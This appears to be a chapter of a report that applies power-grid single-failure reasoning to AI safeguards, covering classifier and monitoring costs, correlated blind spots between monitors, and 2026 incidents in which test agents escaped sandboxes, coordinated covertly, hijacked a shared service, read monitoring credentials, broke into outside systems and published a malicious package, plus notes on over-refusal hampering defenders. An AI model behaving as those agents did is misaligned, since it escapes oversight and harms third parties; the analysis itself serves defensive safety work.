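Experiments at lower levels of reliability give reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

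Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the analyst believed beforehand. For an analyst who starts with no information and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 percent. To be equally confident of a million more, the analyst needs either a million failure-free hours or a strong belief in the system from the start. That belief could come from the developer's record, but this is usually short. If a method has produced a good enough system eight times out of eight, one formula gives a 90 percent chance that it will do so again, which is far too low for an aircraft.

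Both papers leave open the possibility that a developer may have built highly reliable software but be unable to prove this before years of use. The requirement is reasonable because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that its safety does not depend on software this reliable.

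### Reasons to reach the target

When testing cannot show whether a system meets its risk target, the estimate depends on the analyst's model, and the analyst often works for the organisation that needs to pass. Butler and Finelli warn that very strict requirements create a "great incentive" to build models that can produce the necessary numbers.

An analyst can get a risk estimate under the limit without inventing anything. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 20,000. If the calculation has five uncertain inputs, and the analyst chooses a defensible value for each that halves the result, the estimate falls to 1 in 32,000 and passes. A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time may find nothing unreasonable.

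The information an analyst starts with can already be too optimistic, as it was in Texas. Of 153 power plant owners and operators that the inquiry surveyed in ERCOT, 147 had submitted declarations that they had prepared or would prepare for winter. About 82 percent of those 147 had at least one unit that failed or lost output because of freezing. The declarations may have been honest, since the rules set no minimum standard for a winter plan. But the owners had little to gain from admitting that a plant might freeze, and FERC and NERC found the owners' projections too ambitious.

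### What a rough estimate is good for

These objections are strongest against an estimate meant to prove a system safe. Some decisions need much less precision. The Dallas analysts argued that if a severe freeze strikes Texas every ten years, it would be worth spending up to $430 million a year on prevention, even on their low estimate of the damage. If freezes were half as frequent, the limit would be $215 million, so a $50 million programme would be worthwhile either way.

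Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least some cases, and that developers who merely follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

Rough estimates can also rank options if their errors affect all the options similarly. Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous here because it makes redundancy look better than it is. In the earlier example of two relays, an analyst who assumed independence would wrongly rank adding a third relay of the same kind above buying one of the two from another manufacturer.

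An analyst can at least state how far the result depends on such assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to do this, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If A means that all the assumptions hold, then:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if A holds) + P(A is false)

If a model gives a risk of one in a million, but the analyst is only 99 percent sure of the model's assumptions, the upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 100. The true risk may be much lower, but the analyst would need better evidence for the assumptions to show that.

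A deterministic test still requires these judgments, because someone has to decide which failures are likely enough to include. NERC did this when it classed a three-phase fault combined with a protection failure as an extreme event. ERCOT made a similar choice when it left out the combination of high demand, many outages and little wind. If it had published a probability for that combination, critics could have asked whether it had treated the three as independent.

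## What each approach costs

With any safety test, operators give up capacity or performance to pass, analysts spend time and money on studies and data, and some harm still occurs. The N-1 rule is fairly easy to check, but in the three-line example it leaves a third of the capacity idle. A probabilistic risk target can free some of that capacity, but it requires more analysis and sometimes results in more interruptions. Planners have to put a price on lost power to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

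### The value of lost load

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not delivered. Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Reliability Criteria*, use it to combine the costs of running a grid into one total:

Total cost = preventive action + corrective action + value of lost load × energy not supplied

The cost of an outage differs a lot between customers and between hours. Norway's regulator therefore uses separate figures for households, industry, trade, agriculture and public services. Weizenegger explains in *Benefits of a probabilistic approach in a real system development study* that the cost depends on how long the outage lasts, when it happens and whether the power company announced it in advance.

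In the three-line example, raising the flow from 1,000 to 1,200 MW adds about 5,250 MWh of unserved energy a year. At $10,000 per MWh, that costs customers $52.5 million. In return, the lines can bring in about 1.75 million MWh a year that local power stations would otherwise have to generate. The larger flow pays only if power is at least $30 per MWh cheaper at the far end of the lines than in the city:

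Break-even price gap = $52.5 million ÷ 1.75 million MWh ≈ $30 per MWh

A quicker way to find the break-even gap is to multiply the value of lost load, $10,000, by the chance that at least one line is out, 0.3 percent, which gives $30. This works because the city loses the extra 200 MW whenever at least one line is out. The amount of extra power cancels out, so the gap would be the same for 1,100 or 1,400 MW. If either the value of lost load or the chance of an outage doubles, so does the gap.

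| Conditions | Chance of losing the extra power | Break-even price gap per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal weather | 0.3% | $30 |
| Storm, with outages ten times as likely | 3% | about $300 |
| Normal weather, local backup that responds 99 times in 100 | 0.003% | $0.30 |
| Storm, same backup | 0.03% | $3 |

The backup figures leave out the cost of keeping local stations ready, which could easily exceed 30 cents. They also depend on the backup being no less reliable in a storm.

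Suppose there is no backup and the price gap is $50. In a calm hour, the larger flow saves $10,000 and causes about $6,000 of expected outage costs. In a stormy hour, the saving is the same but the expected outage costs are about $59,000. With 100 stormy hours a year, running at 1,200 MW all year gains about $30 million compared with the N-1 limit. Dropping back to 1,000 MW during storms gains about $35 million. In this example, the N-1 limit is too strict for most of the year and about right in bad weather.

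### Savings in published comparisons

Heylen and colleagues compared six rules on two small test grids, using Norwegian values of lost load. Four of the rules appear below, with total costs scaled so that the N-1 rule equals 100. The minutes measure the yearly loss of supply as the length of a whole-grid blackout that would lose the same energy.

| Rule | Cost, 5-node grid | Minutes lost | Cost, 24-node grid | Minutes lost |
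| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-1 | 100 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Probabilistic, no planned power cuts | 34.6 | 0.005 | 88.7 | 0.29 |
| Probabilistic, power cuts allowed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| Probabilistic, power cuts limited for each customer group | 34.5 | 0.19 | 88.4 | 0.31 |

Most of the saving on both grids comes from weighing preventive action against the expected cost of corrective action, which doesn't increase customers' minutes without power. Allowing power cuts as well saves a further 7 or 8 percentage points but multiplies those minutes by almost 50 on the larger grid.

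The 65 percent saving on the five-node grid is unlikely to carry over to a real one, and Heylen and colleagues warn against generalising from the numbers. The saving was only 11 percent on the larger test grid, where the operator had more options. The simulated N-1 operator also used corrective action only as a last resort, whereas many real operators already rely on it and so have less to gain. The model assumed independent outages and left out instability, and both simplifications make running a grid closer to its limits look safer than it is.

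Tests on real grids support the same conclusion, but their results are hard to reduce to a single figure. As part of the GARPUR project, the French grid operator RTE simulated a year of operation in south-eastern France under four rules. According to GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017), a strictly preventive N-1 rule cost more than the probabilistic rule and barely changed reliability. Adding some double failures to the list could raise costs again for little benefit. When the engineers raised the failure rates, the probabilistic rule produced nearly the same decisions as N-1, as it does during a storm in the three-line example.

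RTE's engineers were cautious about these results. They had assumed that any failed corrective action would black out the grid, which counts heavily against a rule that relies on corrective action. But they had also ignored voltage problems and the first seconds after a fault, which probably favours the same rule. After the Iberian blackout of 2025, leaving out voltage problems looks like the more serious flaw.

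The best-known saving comes from an investment decision by Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, which had to choose between two ways of expanding the network that supplies the Stavanger area. Statnett estimated failure rates for 68 components, simulated the consequences of each failure, and added the expected cost of interruptions to the cost of building and running each option. *The GARPUR Project* (Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the less secure option was about 25 percent cheaper for society, a saving of roughly €130 million. Most of the saving came from lower construction costs.

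This figure compares two designs for one area, so it doesn't mean that Norway could save 25 percent by dropping the N-1 rule. Weizenegger also lists two improvements still to be made: accounting for failures that depend on wind and lightning, and for multiple failures in severe weather. Those events are the most likely to make the more secure option worth its price. However, interruptions caused by faults on Norway's transmission grid cost customers only €5.5 million in 2015, so €130 million would cover almost 24 such years. That gap is large, although one year without a major blackout is weak evidence about the long run.

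The project's final report, GARPUR (2017), describes a similar study by the research institute SINTEF, in which raising the transfer limits for one Norwegian region considerably reduced the cost of power and hardly changed the expected cost of interruptions. But in the three-line example, exceeding the N-1 limit multiplied unserved energy by 400. A real limit may include margins that the example lacks, so operators can't assume that risk always rises steeply there.

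### Who gains and who loses power

A lower total cost can still shift large losses onto some people. In the three-line example with a $50 price gap, the larger flow saves $87.6 million a year on power, and outages cost $52.5 million. If the city's customers share the saving, everyone's bill falls a little. But when one line fails, the operator cuts off only a sixth of the demand. If it always chose the same neighbourhoods, they would lose power for about 26 hours a year. Rotating the cuts would reduce this to a little over four hours for each neighbourhood.

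An operator that minimises total cost has a reason not to rotate power cuts among customers, because it is cheapest to cut off those with the lowest value of lost load, who will often be households. When Heylen and colleagues put the five-node grid under more stress, their index of inequality between customers (from 0 to 1) was 0.35 under N-1 and 0.82 under the probabilistic rule with unlimited cuts. Limiting the cuts to each customer group reduced it to 0.58. On the 24-node grid, inequality was slightly lower under the probabilistic rule than under N-1, because the power cuts were spread over more people.

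Local power stations would also lose some of the money operators pay them to run as a precaution. Wehenkel and colleagues recommend that any comparison of rules show the gains and losses for each group, because people who expect to lose may reject a change that benefits society as a whole.

### The cost of data and analysis

The savings above exclude the cost of the analysis itself. Heylen and colleagues rate data needs and ease of use on a separate scale instead of converting them to money. For a single snapshot of a real 450-node grid with simplified physics, they cite computing times of 1.5 hours for an N-1 optimisation and 9 hours for a probabilistic one. Operators can also check the N-1 rule without optimisation, which is much faster.

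Computers are probably the smaller expense. A risk calculation needs years of records on failures, repair times and interruption costs. Statnett had these because it shares a standard reporting system with every Norwegian distribution company. Elsewhere, missing records are one of the largest obstacles, according to the Swedish report *Hybridmetod för riskbaserad värdering av driftsäkerhet* (Energiforsk, 2020). GARPUR took seven grid operators and 12 universities and research centres four years, and its software was still a prototype at the end. Wehenkel and colleagues call for industrial software, new data collection and regulatory changes, but there seems to be no published estimate of what this would cost a typical operator.

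### What AI safeguards cost to run

For AI, the nearest equivalent of idle line capacity is computing power that a developer spends on safeguards rather than serving users or doing research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring inference (the running of a trained model) adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored inference uses. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

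The compute overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the overhead reflects OpenAI's internal research. It is therefore a poor guide to how much monitoring would add to a customer's bill.

Delay may cost more than computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, 2026, its largest planned such run was still on hold, and many workloads involving its upcoming Astra model were waiting for engineers to move them to more isolated environments. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no amount. Skipping safeguards also had consequences. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after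 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic's classifiers have become much cheaper to run. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer version adds about 1 percent and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. These classifiers mainly screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrower task than that of OpenAI's monitoring, so the 1 percent and 20 percent figures don't show that one company is more efficient.

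A classifier that wrongly refuses few requests on average can still cause serious problems for some users. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 harmless requests comes from a specialist whose work resembles an attack, and that half of the wrong refusals fall on these specialists. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of all harmless requests, it refuses a quarter of theirs. Bianco (2026) raises this kind of problem in *The safety penalty*, arguing that restrictive models hamper cybersecurity teams responding to attacks, while the attackers face no such limits.

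### Paying for a spare safeguard

If a developer meets a single-failure criterion by adding a spare safeguard with the same overhead as the original, total overhead doubles. It would rise from 1 percent to 2 percent for a classifier like Anthropic's, and from 20 percent to 40 percent for monitoring like OpenAI's. If either classifier can block a request, wrong refusals could also nearly double, just as two relays trip wrongly almost twice as often as one.

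The single-failure rule could also undo some of the recent savings in compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate design in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a larger one, which uses three times as much compute per exchange. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the design averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. But the larger classifier never receives an attack that the small one misses, so it is not a backup. To make it one, the developer would have to run it on all traffic, which would take 1.33 units per exchange, about three times as much.

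The lines on a grid can share their spare capacity, so the N-1 rule becomes relatively cheaper as the number of lines grows. A second classifier cannot replace a failed sandbox, so an AI developer may need a separate spare for each kind of safeguard. The rule would cost less where safeguards already overlap. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could back up a classifier at almost no extra running cost, if its refusals were strong enough to stop attackers on their own. No developer appears to have published the cost of making a backup that strong.

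### Paying for a risk estimate

A numerical risk target shifts much of the expense to testing. Anthropic had people attack its newest classifier system for more than 1,700 hours, and in 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness. If the attempts were independent, that result would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 42,000 succeed. Showing a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence, again with only one success, would take about 4.7 million attempts. At the same pace, that is 41,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $200 an hour, testing costs would rise from about $340,000 to $8 million.

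Real attempts are not independent, because testers learn from each failure, and their skill matters as well as their number. In the tests of the intermediate design, participants in a bounty programme made 569,000 queries without finding a single method that drew nearly fully detailed answers to every target question. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme later found broadly effective methods, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Many hours of ordinary testing may be a poor substitute for fewer hours of expert work. Testers also have to start again when the system changes, and Anthropic's tests used almost 1.7 million queries across four designs.

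Beyond testing, developers need experts to build the risk model and outsiders to review it. No public figures seem to exist for the full cost of a quantified safety case for an advanced AI model, or for an AI equivalent of the value of lost load, such as the cost of a wrongly refused request. Without them, a break-even calculation for a safeguard has to rely on invented inputs. For example, if monitoring costs $20 million a year and the disaster it guards against would do $10 billion of damage, it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. The developer can get the $20 million from its computing bill, but it has to estimate the damage and the reduction in risk.

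## Testing AI safeguards one failure at a time

A developer that cannot estimate how far a safeguard lowers the risk of a disaster can still test what happens without it. On a grid, the planner chooses a starting state, removes a component, simulates the result and compares it with fixed limits. The same procedure for AI safeguards would have six steps:

1. Name the unacceptable outcome, such as a user getting usable help with a weapon, or a model reaching the internet without permission.
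2. List the safeguards and the services they share, such as a login system, a store of logs or an on-call team.
3. Note which safeguards are off in the state under assessment.
4. Remove each safeguard and each shared service in turn, along with everything that depends on it.
5. Test what remains, and compare the result with a limit.
6. Decide how long the system may run in its weakened state, and what staff must do before that time is up.

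The starting state matters because developers often turn safeguards off on purpose, for example to measure the most a model can do. Grid operators similarly take power lines out of service for maintenance.

Shared services are easy to leave off the list. If a classifier and a monitoring system both read the same log, a fault in the log disables both. The model behind a safeguard can also change without notice. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had AI models judge whether another AI system's proposed actions were dangerous. For one judge, a version Yang had not requested answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only trace of the switch was a field recording the model used for each call.

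A developer can disconnect a classifier, but refusal training is part of the model itself, so the nearest substitute for removing it is to test a version of the model without safety training, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls "helpful-only". Testers should then attack the system with all the remaining safeguards running together, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes they fail independently. They should also know which safeguard is missing, since real attackers may find out.

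### A hypothetical assistant

Suppose an AI assistant faces 100 serious misuse attempts a year. Refusal training misses 10 percent of them, a classifier misses 5 percent, and account monitoring, which bans suspicious users, misses 20 percent. An attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, the share that succeeds is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1 percent.

| Missing safeguard | Share of attempts that succeed | Successes a year |
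| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Refusal training | 1% | 1 |
| Classifier | 2% | 2 |
| Account monitoring | 0.5% | 0.5 |

When a grid loses a line, the surviving lines either can or cannot carry the load within their ratings. AI safeguards let some attempts through even when they all work, so the single-failure test needs a limit on how many attempts may succeed. If losing the classifier allows two successes a year, the assistant passes under a limit of two but fails under a limit of one. This limit is a small risk target, but the test still requires less analysis than a full risk calculation because nobody has to estimate how often the classifier will break down.

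If the limit is one success a year, the developer cannot pass by improving the classifier, because the assistant fails when the classifier is missing. The developer would have to halve the share of attempts that either refusal training or monitoring misses, or add another safeguard that stops half of what gets past both.

The developer could also pass by relabelling its safeguards. Suppose the classifier consists of two screens, one for requests and one for answers, and each independently misses about 22 percent of attempts. If the developer lists the screens as separate safeguards, losing one allows only about 0.45 successes a year. The worst single loss is then refusal training, which allows exactly one success a year, so the unchanged assistant passes. An assessor can prevent this by listing the model that runs both screens as a shared service.

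The same figures give the time allowed for repair. If the developer accepts at most 0.01 expected successes per outage, the assistant can run for about 1.8 days without the classifier, 3.7 days without refusal training, or 7.3 days without monitoring. These limits assume a steady flow of attempts. If attackers heard about a classifier outage and made all of the year's attempts that day, two would succeed.

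The N-1-1 question is what would happen if a second safeguard failed after the first. If the classifier and monitoring both failed, ten of the 100 attempts a year would succeed. After losing the classifier, staff could prepare for a monitoring failure by restricting the assistant to verified users. If that cut attempts to 10 a year, the assistant would allow 0.2 successes a year without the classifier, and one if monitoring failed as well.

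### Partial failures and attackers

AI safeguards often get worse without failing completely, whereas a grid line is usually either in service or out of it. Suppose users start asking about a subject that the training data covered badly, and all three of the assistant's miss rates double. The assistant then allows 0.8 successes a year, eight times as many as before and almost as many as with no refusal training. A test that removes one safeguard and leaves the others at full strength doesn't cover this state. Spain's grid had a similar weakness in 2025, when many power plants controlled the voltage less well than the operator assumed. A developer could add a test in which every safeguard gets worse at once, but it would have to decide how much worse.

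Safeguards that pass doubtful cases to a person are also hard to score. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if a referral to a human counted as a catch, and 9.8 percent if it did not. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right figure depends on whether someone is available to handle the referrals, so the review team belongs on the list of shared services.

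Attackers look for weak points. Suppose the classifier misses 5 percent of attempts because it never catches one method, which 5 of the year's 100 attempts happen to use. If the method becomes public and every attacker switches to it, the classifier catches nothing, and two attempts a year succeed, the same number as with no classifier. It is therefore reasonable to represent a safeguard that attackers have learned to beat by removing it completely, rather than by using its average miss rate.

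Attackers can also try again. If one attacker makes ten independent attempts from different accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent when all three safeguards work and about 18 percent without the classifier.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven layered safeguards on two older open models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They found that multiplying the layers' separate miss rates understated how much got through, and that a safeguard's strength depended on the adversary.

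### Safeguards with the same blind spots

Safeguards that share a model or similar training data may miss the same attempts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two checkers fail together. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent:

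P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The assistant's refusal training misses 10 percent of attempts, and its classifier misses 5 percent. If their misses are independent, both safeguards miss 0.5 percent of attempts. If refusal training misses everything that the classifier misses, both miss 5 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 2.5 percent. The table shows the number of successful attempts per year in each case, assuming that monitoring is independent of both safeguards.

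| Missing safeguard | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Complete overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Account monitoring | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The overlap between refusal training and the classifier makes no difference when either is missing. It matters most when monitoring is missing, because they are then the only safeguards left. Multiplying their miss rates ignores the overlap and would give 0.5 in every column of the last row, so developers need to test the remaining safeguards together. If the overlap is complete, removing refusal training doesn't change the total, so the test also shows when a safeguard adds nothing.

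A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least some tasks. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for simple detectors that read the models' internal activity. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9 percent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 percent when they came from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

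Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by giving both checkers a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, this test can't distinguish them from checkers that accept only the true one. Checkers trained to be consistent mostly make this second kind of error.

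Yang's judges had a task closer to real safety monitoring. The collection included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, such as destructive commands.

| Safeguards | Each alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules search the text of an action for known patterns and use no AI model. They stopped about seven-eighths of the actions one judge missed, while a second judge stopped only half. Using judges from different companies helped little.

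A weaker safeguard can therefore be worth more than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguards. Adding a second classifier that misses half of the attempts that get past the assistant's first three safeguards would cut successful attempts from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. Adding a safeguard that misses 20 percent of attempts, independently of the others, would cut them to 0.02, even if the second classifier performed better when tested alone.

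Yang's results show limits to using a set of rules as a backup. The rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions in a subject area they were not written for. Adding rules for cloud services lowered their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed. Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges were independent, and the study did not test attacks adapted to get past both. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

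Better models may not make failures more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. In one data set, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Programs written by AI also tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson found with programs written by people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs from twelve models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

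### Alignment techniques and their failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to the methods that developers use, or might use, to make a model's aims match people's. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In their analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

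- The abilities of AI systems grow very large or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

A developer that used all three techniques and removed them one at a time would always have two left, so the model might appear to pass a single-failure test. But any one of the five conditions could defeat all three. An assessor should therefore test the loss of all the techniques that share an assumption as a single failure, as grid planners do with the loss of two circuits on the same tower.

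Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure modes. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, which may expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that is linked to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think these two techniques share only one failure mode, in which training carries over to new situations in unsafe ways, but whether debate works in practice is an open question.

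They assign the fewest failure modes to Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which are harder to adopt. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about both approaches. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as free of deception and of collusion between AI systems, but the text lists both as possible problems.

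The analysis is more useful as a list of assumptions to test than as evidence about how often techniques fail together. Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Its marks are mostly yes or no, so a technique that fails once in a thousand cases could get the same mark as one that fails half the time. They also left out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a badly trained model, though developers often rely on these as backups.

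### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

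For a single-failure test, the unacceptable outcome would be a model reaching the internet. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. The instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its released products were also absent. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they were not running on these tests. The remaining safeguards were the isolation, the models' own training, and security staff who received alerts.

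The isolation depended on an internal service that supplied software to many sandboxes and had its own internet connection. When that service failed to contain the agents, nothing else automatically blocked them. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. An assessor who counted each sandbox as a separate barrier would have missed the service they shared.

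The setup would have failed a single-failure test before any model ran, even if the assessor had not known about the shared service. Removing "the sandbox" from the list would have left only the models' training and the on-call staff, and OpenAI had no good evidence that either could keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but those tests could not show what would happen without it.

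Staff also had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to one of these tests. They decided that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline and made repairs.

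OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, according to OpenAI's technical report. As in Ohio in 2003, the people who had to restore security did not know what they had lost. They had also repaired the broken layer without adding a second one, so the next unknown flaw let agents reach the internet again.

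Two safeguards that were off might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In an evaluation it built afterwards, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for.

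Measuring a model's abilities may require turning off the classifiers, but it does not require turning off every monitor. A monitor that steps in only when an agent leaves the sandbox would not change the score of an agent that stays inside. But the monitor would have to be separate from the sandbox's isolation. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

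### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software site, and 15 real systems installed it.

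The isolation in these tests was never in place, which made this a latent failure rather than a failure under attack. Anthropic noticed the problem only when it went through old records in July 2026, and it did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

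| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers against cyberattacks | Off for the test | Off for the test |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed at a shared service | Left open by mistake |
| Real-time monitoring of the model | Not running | Not running |
| Instructions that set limits | Production instructions absent | No limits on where to search |
| The model's own training | Failed in many runs, though some agents refused | Failed in most runs, though one model stopped |
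| Staff | Underestimated several warnings | Found the earliest incident about seven months later |

Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on a released model would have blocked all three. The classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.

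A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The same mistaken belief could therefore have caused both the model's judgment and the monitor meant to check it to fail. A monitor that looked only at network traffic would not have depended on what the model wrote.

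Anthropic argues that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail", which amounts to a single-failure criterion with the model's training as the backup. Its own results suggest that this backup is still weak. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate may overstate how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

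Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The distinction matters less for a single-failure test, because the open connection and the models' behaviour were both failures, and the harm required both.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. The company also asks partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to run a monitor based on either a model or fixed rules. Yang's results are a reason to use both kinds of monitor.

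### One compromise must not be enough

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had designed new controls for higher-risk research so that a single compromise "does not, by itself," give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is a single-failure criterion, although OpenAI does not call it one. It specifies the unacceptable outcome and applies whether the compromise is in the model's own workspace or in a service that supports it. There are now two barriers to network access, one around each sandbox and another around the wider group of computers.

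OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, is less strict. It describes separate layers meant to "reduce the likelihood" that a single failure leads to unauthorised access. An assessor could check the August 18 wording by disabling one barrier and attacking the other, but would need a figure for that likelihood to check the later wording. Neither version makes clear whether a misconfiguration counts as a compromise. It should count, since Anthropic's models got online without breaking through any barrier.

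More fundamentally, the criterion suits AI agents less well than grids, where a second line rarely fails soon after the first unless the two losses are connected. An agent that has beaten one barrier can go straight on to the next, and OpenAI's agents combined several flaws and shared what they found. The second failure then has the same cause as the first, so the important question is the N-1-1 one of how much time staff have before the second failure.

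OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In July, agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to stop them. Responding in about an hour is a great improvement, but it may still be too slow for faster agents. The METR and Redwood inquiry found that the July agents needed only four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked on the whole test. OpenAI was also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

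## Putting numbers on the risk of an AI deployment

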